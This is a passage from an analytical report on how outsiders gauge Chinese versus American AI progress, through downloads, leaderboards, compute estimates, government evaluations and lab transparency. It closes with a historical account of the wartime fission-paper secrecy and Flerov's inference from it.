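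*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024) found that joint papers had more impact than either country's other AI papers. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because strong researchers may be more likely to find foreign partners and because both countries benefit.

*Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) attributes the growth in Chinese AI research mainly to China's own efforts and secondarily to learning from abroad. It also found that Chinese researchers were first authors on over 75% of the AI papers they wrote with Americans after 2018. The first author has usually done most of the work, so the American coauthors often saw a Chinese project from the inside. DeepSeek also complicates the case for restrictions, because nearly all of its researchers were educated in China.

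The case for restrictions is strongest for work with military uses and for training people, and much weaker for joint papers, which anyone can read once they are published. The Quincy Institute favors "smart openness", with precise safeguards around sensitive technologies and open access to fundamental research. This distinction is hard to apply to a partner like the Beijing Institute of Technology, which does both civilian and defense research.

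## Code repositories, model hubs and leaderboards

An analyst who no longer knows anyone at a Chinese laboratory may still be able to download its model. Z.ai posted the weights of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face in June 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, copied the weights onto its own servers and tested the model there. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated three weeks after the model was released.

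### What code and weights reveal

Researchers increasingly post the code behind their papers. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences. The share of experimental papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. An outsider with the code can try to rerun an experiment instead of guessing at the details, but this often fails. Coakley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers could run the code of only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers. In another study, researchers reproduced six of the seven papers that came with both code and data.

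For a leading model, the weights are more useful than the code, because few outsiders could afford to train the model again. Anyone with enough chips can run the weights and test the model on questions its developer has never seen. CAISI has a private test called PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. If CAISI ran PortBench through Z.ai's own service, Z.ai would receive the questions and could train its next model on them.

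The files also show how many parameters the model has and how they are arranged, but not what data the developer trained it on, how much data there was, or how many earlier attempts failed.

Even with the weights, a tester has to choose which version to run. CAISI used a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its customers. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two public tests.

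### Estimating the training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations that went into training a model. The standard estimate is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the computer does about two calculations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Many Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. The estimate should include only these active parameters. According to Luong, Alibaba's flagship open Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Luong lists 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3-Max, a larger model in the same series. If Alibaba used the same amount of data for both, the smaller model took:

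6 × (22 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴ calculations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives the same figure and rates it "Likely". An analyst who used all 235 billion parameters would get an answer almost 11 times too high.

The result can help check a company's claims about its chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a plausible figure for an Nvidia H100, a cluster of 2,000 would need about 70 days to train the model. If a company claimed to have trained it in a week on that cluster, the claim or the token count would be wrong.

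The token count is the weak point, because outsiders can't verify the developer's figure. The formula also leaves out failed runs, experiments, most of the training after the main run, and the training of any stronger model whose outputs the developer used.

Estimates of training compute are much less reliable when a model's weights aren't public. Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through an API, which lets customers query the model on the company's servers. Epoch AI estimates Qwen3-Max's training compute at 1.5 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations and labels the estimate "Speculative". Training on 36 trillion tokens with that much compute implies about 70 billion active parameters, but nobody outside Alibaba can check that number.

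Compute is also a poor guide to how good a model is. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, and an version of Alibaba's open Qwen3 model both came out in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 100 times as much compute, though its figure for Grok is speculative. Yet Grok 4 scored only 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, against 145.8 for Qwen. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart on the same index. Alibaba may have used its compute more efficiently, or the tests may overstate Qwen's ability.

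### Downloads and derivatives

Total downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face overtook those of American models in August 2025, according to ATOM project figures cited by Luong. Luong also cites a ranking by staff of a US congressional commission of models with more than three billion parameters, covering the month to 8 December 2025. Seven of the ten most downloaded were Chinese, and developers were uploading derivatives of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate of derivatives of American ones.

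The staff counted a derivative whenever someone adapted, merged or compressed a model and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. Ten compressed copies of one Qwen model therefore count as ten derivatives, while a version that a bank adapts and keeps private doesn't count.

The most downloaded model in that ranking was a small ByteDance model that writes captions for videos. ByteDance had built it on one of Alibaba's models, which ranked fifth. A captioning model can be very useful without being close to the best model in China. A model with a trillion parameters is too large for most people to run, so it may get few downloads however good it is.

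Many downloads are also automated. A company with 100 servers that each fetch a fresh copy every day adds 3,000 downloads a month, while another company might download the model once and serve a million customers with it. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from ModelScope, a Chinese hub, so they are a better measure of use abroad than of use in China.

Counts of open models vary by source. In Epoch's database, the running total for China rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, while the total for the United States rose from 213 to 622. China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509 Chinese models in July 2025 and said that China had passed the United States. Luong notes that some counts treat every adapted version as a separate model, which can inflate a country's total.

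The House Committee on Homeland Security (November 2026) found that American businesses were already widely using Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use was hard to track. Once a company has downloaded a model, the hub has no record of how much the company uses it.

### How leaderboards work

Some leaderboards rank models by votes. On Arena, the best known of these, people choose the better of two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. A model gains more points for beating a highly rated opponent, as a chess player does. Voters can easily judge whether an answer is clear or a web page looks good, but they are less likely to notice a subtle mistake in a proof.

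Other leaderboards give all models the same fixed test, such as a set of exam questions or bugs in real software, and report the percentage each one gets right. Once the best models all score above 95%, the test can no longer distinguish between them.

Composite indices combine many tests. CAISI uses a method from educational testing that estimates how capable each model is and how hard each question is at the same time:

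chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI scales its scores so that every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. In CAISI (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the questions that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving.

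An index depends heavily on which tests go into it. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so the single abstract reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, counted for as much as all three mathematics tests together. DeepSeek scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, while GPT-5.5 scored 79%. In mathematics, DeepSeek tied with GPT-5.5 on one test and trailed it by 3 points on each of the other two. The newsletter Interconnects AI criticised the choice of tests because a few of them can greatly change the overall gap.

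### How scores mislead

Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular kind of question. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers do more of this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside hosting companies, which may serve them badly.

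CAISI's results on two software tests show how hard it is to prove that a developer has trained on the questions.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

DeepSeek is 5 points behind Opus on the public test and 16 behind on the private one. The wider gap looks suspicious, but PortBench may be better at separating the strongest models from the rest, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same two scores as DeepSeek.

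Developers also choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI, which had chosen its tests before seeing any results, found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Developers choose the test conditions too. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Kimi K3* that all the published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3 came from its maximum-effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than its American rivals use on similar tests.

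If a leaderboard lets developers test several versions in private and publish only one, luck will inflate the published scores. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average.

Test setups also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics with a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Interconnects AI objects that CAISI and Epoch both test coding with a simple standard setup, although developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools. A standard setup makes comparisons fair, but it may understate what a model can do for a customer who uses the right tools.

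### Government tests of Chinese models

According to NIST, the US AI Action Plan directs the agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate China's frontier models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025, and that November it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model yet. In April 2026, it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. It also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

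The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. It also suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. That is a reasonable worry about an American agency that grades Chinese products, but British tests ease it somewhat, at least on hacking.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had also found the two models comparable in cyber skills. These government tests gave analysts cyber results for GLM-5.2, whose developer, Z.ai, had published none.

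GLM-5.2 did less well in a longer test called "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests than short ones. A model may also get stuck because it loses track of a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

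In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot had released its weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known software flaws, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

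Days earlier, Kimi K3 had reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that it was the first Chinese model to do so. Arena's voters judge the code a model writes, which is a different skill from breaking into software, so both results can be right. But an analyst who saw only the leaderboard might have concluded that China had caught up.

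The institutes ran the American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. The public gets versions that refuse more requests, so the gap between what people can do with American and Chinese models may be smaller than these tests suggest.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which no model, open or closed, was clearly better. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

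The estimated lag between open and closed models depends on how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025, scored 153.5, so on the scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, so Epoch treats an open model as level if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of its statistical re-runs. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

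Other estimates from 2026 range from four months to eight:

| Source | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May | Best open models, many kinds of test | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, September | Open models, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 |
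| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

AISI's range of 4 to 7 months was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. But AISI warned that open models might not match the large jumps that American models had made that April. Epoch's October figure is consistent with the gap having grown again, though Epoch used different tests.

All of these estimates compare models that testers could use, so they don't show how far apart the laboratories are internally. Epoch AI acknowledges that the leading closed labs don't always release their most capable models. Its table includes one marked "Unreleased", a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, which has no score on the index. To estimate the gap between what the labs have built, an analyst would need to know how long each side holds a finished model before releasing it:

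gap in development = gap in release + American delay − Chinese delay

Outsiders rarely know how long American or Chinese companies wait to release a finished model. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies wait one, a four-month gap in release means a six-month gap in development. If the delays are reversed, the development gap is only two months.

### What labs keep off the hub

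A hub contains only the models that developers choose to post, and they may hold back their best. Alibaba was keeping some weights private well before it withheld those of its newest flagship in November 2026. Epoch AI's table lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through an API, so China's draft export ban may not have been the main reason for the November decision. The House Committee on Homeland Security concluded that Chinese open models had entered a "monetization phase", and a company that wants paying customers has a good reason to keep its best weights private.

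Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus made little difference to estimates of China's best released models in the spring of 2026. The model scored 149.1 on Epoch's index, slightly below Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released with its weights about three weeks later. But an analyst who looks only at model hubs will underestimate China's progress if the best Chinese model is available only through an API. For example, if that model is four months behind the frontier and the best Chinese model with open weights is seven months behind, the analyst would report a seven-month lag.

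Outsiders can still test a model through an API, but they can't count its parameters. The developer can also see their questions, change the model or close their accounts. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally. Alibaba sold access to the models it kept off the hub, so its case is not evidence that a Chinese lab secretly has a stronger model.

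## How much frontier labs still publish

If a company doesn't put a model on the model hubs, outsiders rely mostly on what it writes about the model. Leading American labs still publish test results and safety research, but most now say very little about how they build their best models. Some Chinese labs say more about their methods, though they also leave out a lot.

### How American labs stopped explaining their models

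American technology companies once published research much as universities do. Google researchers, for example, openly described the transformer in 2017. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) compared AI papers from 25 companies between 2010 and June 2023 and found that Chinese companies scored far lower on citations than the leading American ones.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, was the clearest break with this habit. It gave the model's scores on many exams and tests, but not its size, training data, training method or the computing power used to train it. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. Without the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders couldn't use the standard formula to calculate GPT-4's training compute.

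By 2025 some companies were slow to publish even that kind of report. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4, although it released the weights. Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked about its public promises to release them.

Developers of notable models also rarely share their training code, according to AI Index findings reported in Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Coakley and colleagues found that conference papers, by contrast, have become more likely to share code. An analyst could therefore see AI research becoming more open while the best models became more secret.

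### What start-ups publish

In July 2026 Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, which identified 317 AI unicorns (private companies worth over $1 billion) between 1998 and 2025. Ioannidis had earlier criticised Theranos, a blood-testing company that published no evidence for its claims and turned out to be a fraud. He and his colleagues wanted to know whether AI companies were more willing to let others check their work.

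The count included papers and preprints whose first or last author worked at one of the companies, because those authors have usually done or led most of the work. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) reports 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, or 2,077 in total. More than half of the companies (166) had none.

According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 16 of the 151 companies that published anything produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. That works out to an average of about 78 papers each for those 16 and about six each for the other 135.

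OpenAI received 39.4% of the citations, followed by the Chinese company Megvii with 26.6% and Hugging Face with 6.9%. Megvii had 53 papers with more than 200 citations, while OpenAI had 30. But Megvii makes face-recognition software, so its papers don't show how good Chinese language models are.

Very few people write these papers. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more of them. Of the 1,988 company authors in the study, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute. Some of these papers may have been published more to advance a professor's career than because of a company's publishing policy.

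Ioannidis and his colleagues found essentially no relationship between a company's value and the number of papers it had led (correlation 0.017). They suggest that investors rely on private information or other criteria instead. Counting papers would therefore be a poor way for an analyst to identify the most important AI start-ups.

#### Are start-ups publishing less than before?

The companies led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, or about 0.1%. The worldwide count uses a very broad definition of AI, but 950 papers would still be only about 0.4% of the AI Index's smaller total for 2024.

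The 950 papers are nearly half of the 2,077 that the team found for the period since 1998. If both figures use the same definition, start-ups are publishing much more than they used to, at least partly because there are more of them. The study is good evidence that AI start-ups contribute little to the scientific literature, but it doesn't show a decline in their publishing.

The study also misses a good deal of what companies make public, because it counts only papers and preprints. It leaves out results that appear only in a blog post, in a technical report on the company's website or as released code. Grasso notes that people at Hugging Face call the shift to such outlets the "blogification" of research. The study also excludes papers with no company employee as first or last author, and papers that don't name the company as an author's employer. It covers only privately held companies,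 so Google, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent are not included. The preprint had not been peer reviewed when the press reported on it.

Grasso adds that Chinese companies in the study consistently publish more than American ones. This fits the general impression that Chinese labs are more open, but Megvii's computer vision papers could account for some of the difference.

The comparison with Theranos is limited, because outsiders could not easily check a Theranos blood test but can ask a language model questions and check its answers. A missing paper is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how a company built its model.

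### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, is a better measure of what companies say about their models. A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many uses. The researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, and they count information whether it appears in a journal, a blog post or a report to the researchers themselves. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) divides the indicators into three groups.

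| Group | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream: how the company built the model | 34 | Data sources, amount of data, computing power, chips, cost |
| Model: what it is and how the company released it | 30 | Size, design, models it derives from, test results, risks |
| Downstream: how people use it | 36 | Number of users, government contracts, rules on use, protection for whistleblowers |

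The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025, which news reports usually give as 40. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still cited the 2025 edition and advised caution in interpreting the fall because the criteria had changed.

About half of the fall comes from the choice of companies. The 2025 edition covered 13, four of them for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each, which makes 86 points together. The average for the other nine was:

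(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

Without the newcomers, the average would have fallen from 58 to 49. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 edition covered 14 companies and the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy in 2025.

Companies also cooperated less in 2025. The researchers had begun asking companies to write their own reports in 2024, and much of that year's improvement came from facts that companies first disclosed in those reports. Stanford CRFM reports that 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to write one in 2024, but only 30% agreed in 2025. The researchers had to write the 2025 reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had both written their own the year before. Companies that write their own reports score considerably higher, so Mistral's score may have dropped from 55 to 18 partly because it didn't write one.

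Some companies did disclose less, however. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed its flagship model's training compute, energy use and carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it still wrote its own report.

#### What an analyst can take from the scores

The total score is a poor guide to how much an outsider can learn about a company's methods. Over a third of the points are for disclosing information such as usage rules and customer numbers. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, for Granite 3.3, a model that is not close to the frontier. A company could also score well on whistleblower protection and still hide the size of its model.

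Based on averages given by Wan and colleagues, the American companies Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI scored about 41 on average, well above China's DeepSeek and Alibaba. But Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference between American and foreign companies to the downstream indicators. On basic information about the model, such as its size and design, Google, OpenAI and Amazon scored zero, while DeepSeek and Alibaba each scored at least one point.

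An analyst would do better to ignore the total and look at a few indicators: the model's size, the amount of training data, the computing power, the chips, and whether the developer started from someone else's model. The last helps in judging accusations of distillation. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes high scores on public tests harder to trust.

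The results are already old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) scores models including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, whose developers have all released newer models since.

### What Chinese labs disclose

A company can release its models' weights and still disclose little about its practices. Stanford HAI calls a model open if anyone can get its weights, and a company transparent if it tells the public a significant amount about its practices. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta had all released weights for their models in the index, but their scores averaged only 30.

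DeepSeek has nonetheless told outsiders more than most American labs about how it trains models. Its report on V3, from December 2024, gave the number of active parameters (37 billion), the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the chip time for the main training run (about 2.66 million hours on Nvidia H800s). A reader can check whether these figures fit together. By the standard formula, the training compute was:

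6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Dividing this by the chip time in seconds gives about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second for each chip, which is a plausible speed for an H800. If DeepSeek had secretly used five times as many chip-hours, either the chips ran implausibly slowly or another figure is wrong too. The check can't detect a set of false figures that agree with one another.

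DeepSeek later submitted a paper on its R1 model for peer review, and *Nature* published it in September 2025, eight months after the model came out. Anyone who waited for the journal version would have read it after the industry had already tried the model.

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. ByteDance has mostly kept the weights of its main Doubao models private, but it has published research papers and released smaller models. The transparency index doesn't include Moonshot, ByteDance or Z.ai, so three of China's most important developers have no comparable score.

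Commercial motives probably explain most of this openness. Free weights bring in users whose adaptations help the developer, as Luong described. A detailed report makes the weights easier to use and may reassure foreign customers who would hesitate to trust a Chinese company's word.

The signs of a move towards secrecy in 2026 concern weights and findings rather than methods. For example, Alibaba withheld its newest weights and Z.ai's vulnerability list disappeared, and state pressure may have played a part in both. A Chinese lab could stop releasing weights and still publish a detailed report on how it trained the model, or release the weights without such a report.

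### Results without methods

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, along with an announcement called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI said the results without such proofs could contain errors.

A mathematician can confirm a Lean proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it, so the manuscripts are much stronger evidence of what the model can do than a company's own test scores. But readers can't learn from them how large the model is, how OpenAI trained it, or how many problems it tried and failed to solve. Without the number of failures, readers can't calculate a success rate from the 722 successes. The model would be very reliable if it had tried 1,000 problems and less reliable if it had tried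 100,000, though even then it would be able to do original mathematics.

An analyst needs a foreign lab's results to judge whether it has reached a certain level, but must also know its methods and computing power to judge whether it can stay there or whether an export ban on chips would slow it down. V3's report was useful for the second purpose, and OpenAI's manuscripts are useful only for the first.

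The manuscripts could also distort a paper count. The 317 companies that Ioannidis and his colleagues studied led a combined 950 AI papers in 2025, and one model has now produced three quarters as many in a single release. If a database included such manuscripts, OpenAI might appear to have returned to academic publishing, even though it had disclosed nothing about its methods.

### Why labs keep quiet

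Companies have several reasons to publish less, and each explains only some of what they leave out.

Speed is a good explanation for the lack of journal papers, since peer review can take months and a company may have replaced the model by then. It doesn't explain why the methods are missing, because a company in a hurry can publish its methods in a blog post as easily as its test scores.

Competition probably explains more of the frontier labs' silence about their methods than anything else. A drug company can publish a discovery and rely on a patent to protect it, whereas an AI company that explains a training method mostly helps its rivals. Google published the transformer and patented parts of it, but the rest of the industry has used the idea without paying, as Grasso points out. Competition doesn't explain why DeepSeek, which also has rivals, reveals so much about its methods. A company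 trying to catch up may have less to lose from publishing and more to gain from the attention. If so, Chinese labs might become more secretive as they catch up.

Legal risk mainly affects what companies say about training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors, and a company that lists its sources gives other copyright holders a reason to sue. But the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. It also reviewed the five existing summaries, mostly from small open-source projects, and four passed. Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, supported the research, but the result suggests that the large companies could comply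 if they wanted to.

Safety is harder to assess as a reason for withholding information, because a company worried about competitors has every reason to cite safety instead. Some details, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards, could help someone misuse it. Ten of the 13 companies in the index disclosed nothing about energy, carbon emissions or water. It is hard to see how energy figures would help someone misuse a model, but they could help a competitor, because the energy a training run consumed is a rough guide to how much computing power it used.

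Governments may also want companies to keep quiet for national security reasons. China's draft export ban is the clearest public example, and American labs have their own reasons to keep training methods from foreign rivals. An outsider usually can't distinguish this from commercial secrecy, because a company that already hides its methods from competitors would look the same if its government also told it to.

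## The vanished fission papers and Flerov's inference

In April 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, wrote to Stalin urging nuclear research. One reason he gave was that papers on uranium fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, had vanished from foreign journals. The physicists who stopped publishing wanted to keep a weapon from Hitler, and they took more than a year to agree on how to do this. AI companies, by contrast, usually have commercial reasons for saying little about their methods.

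### Szilard's failed pact

In a chain reaction, each nucleus that splits releases neutrons, which split more nuclei. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist with the secret British patent, began working on the idea in 1933, years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's history based on interviews and the physicists' letters, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about his early versions. They also suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

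News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. No cable came for weeks, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

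Fermi and Szilard had found the neutrons too. German troops had just occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Szilard thought that continuing to withhold them would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read his results and he couldn't read theirs. On 31 March Szilard and a friend cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

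Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, but the French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees, and they feared losing credit and funding to anyone who broke it. They also thought the secret was already out, partly because an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had made the same discovery in February.

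On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments. According to Weart, the paper set off official research in both countries.

### How the papers disappeared

By the end of 1939, a few months after war began in September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain were holding back papers on fission and on anything else of possible military interest. American scientists kept publishing. The US government had set up a uranium committee, but it did very little and left secrecy to the physicists.

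Acting alone, Szilard asked the *Physical Review* in February 1940 not to print his own paper on reactors. In late May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could also undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication.

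The *Physical Review* of 15 June then carried a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step towards Turner's element. They had seen no connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile organised the secrecy. As head of a National Research Council subcommittee on uranium publications, he wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, and they agreed to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed each paper around by mail, released those it judged harmless and withheld the rest. Within a few weeks he controlled what Americans could publish on fission. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that their authors would not lose credit.

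### What Flerov noticed

Flerov knew the subject well enough to notice the change. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron hitting it, and the *Physical Review* published their result. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about old science journals, thinks the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists, but it dropped out of public view.

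Flerov already believed in the bomb before he noticed the missing papers. In late 1941 he got leave to visit Kazan, where his institute had moved to escape the German advance, and spoke there about the military use of nuclear energy. His colleagues were unconvinced. According to a New York Review of Books review of a history by David Holloway, he became more determined when he found no new papers on nuclear physics in American journals.

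The encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* outlines his reasoning. Articles on uranium had appeared regularly before the war and then disappeared, and he concluded that foreign countries had classified the work because they were building a bomb. To infer this from the disappearance, he had to address several other explanations for it.

| Explanation for the missing papers | Could Flerov reject it? |
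|---|---|
| Physicists had lost interest | Yes, because the most important questions about chain reactions were still open |
| The journals no longer reached him | Yes, because he had recent issues with papers on other subjects |
| The physicists had moved to other war work | Only partly, though the United States stayed out of the war until December 1941 |
| Editors were holding back all research of military value | No |

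The last explanation was a real possibility. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all the country's scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Fission papers could have disappeared under such a policy even if nobody was close to building a bomb. TIME also mentioned in the same report that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret, which was a more direct clue than any missing paper.

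Popular accounts often get the details wrong. One version has Flerov reading *Physical Review Letters*, which didn't exist until 1958. The silence was the physicists' own idea and began in 1940, two years before the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program. *停更学术期刊,让美国原子弹计划露了馅*, a Chinese newspaper article by Liu, instead presents it as a slip that gave the project away.

### Was he right?

Flerov was right that the work had become secret, and by April 1942 he was also right about the bomb. The same reasoning would have misled him in the summer of 1940, when Breit's committee was already withholding papers but the American government had no serious bomb program. The silence at that point showed that some physicists were worried about a bomb.

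The silence also looked much the same in countries that had made very different amounts of progress. By 1941 a British committee had studied the idea of a bomb and recommended going ahead. German scientists had official support but were working toward a type of reactor they could never supply with materials. Joliot's colleagues had stopped publishing in 1939, and their work in France ended when the country fell the next year.

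An American who applied Flerov's reasoning to Soviet physics in 1942 would probably have reached the wrong conclusion. Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of Flerov's institute, say that Soviet nuclear research practically stopped after the German invasion of June 1941. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton, had published the first part of a review on fission that year, but the second part, which correctly estimated how much uranium a bomb would need, didn't appear until 1983. Its absence might have led an American to suspect a secret project when the Soviets had put the work aside.

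Vitaly Khlopin, who headed the Soviet Academy of Sciences' uranium commission, noticed the same gap as Flerov at about the same time. According to *Атомная эра*, a history based on the Academy's archive, Soviet military intelligence asked the Academy in May 1942 whether nuclear energy had any practical use, and Khlopin replied that foreign publications had almost stopped over the past year. He considered this the only reason to think that other countries took the work seriously and were doing it in secret. But he thought a weapon very unlikely during the war.

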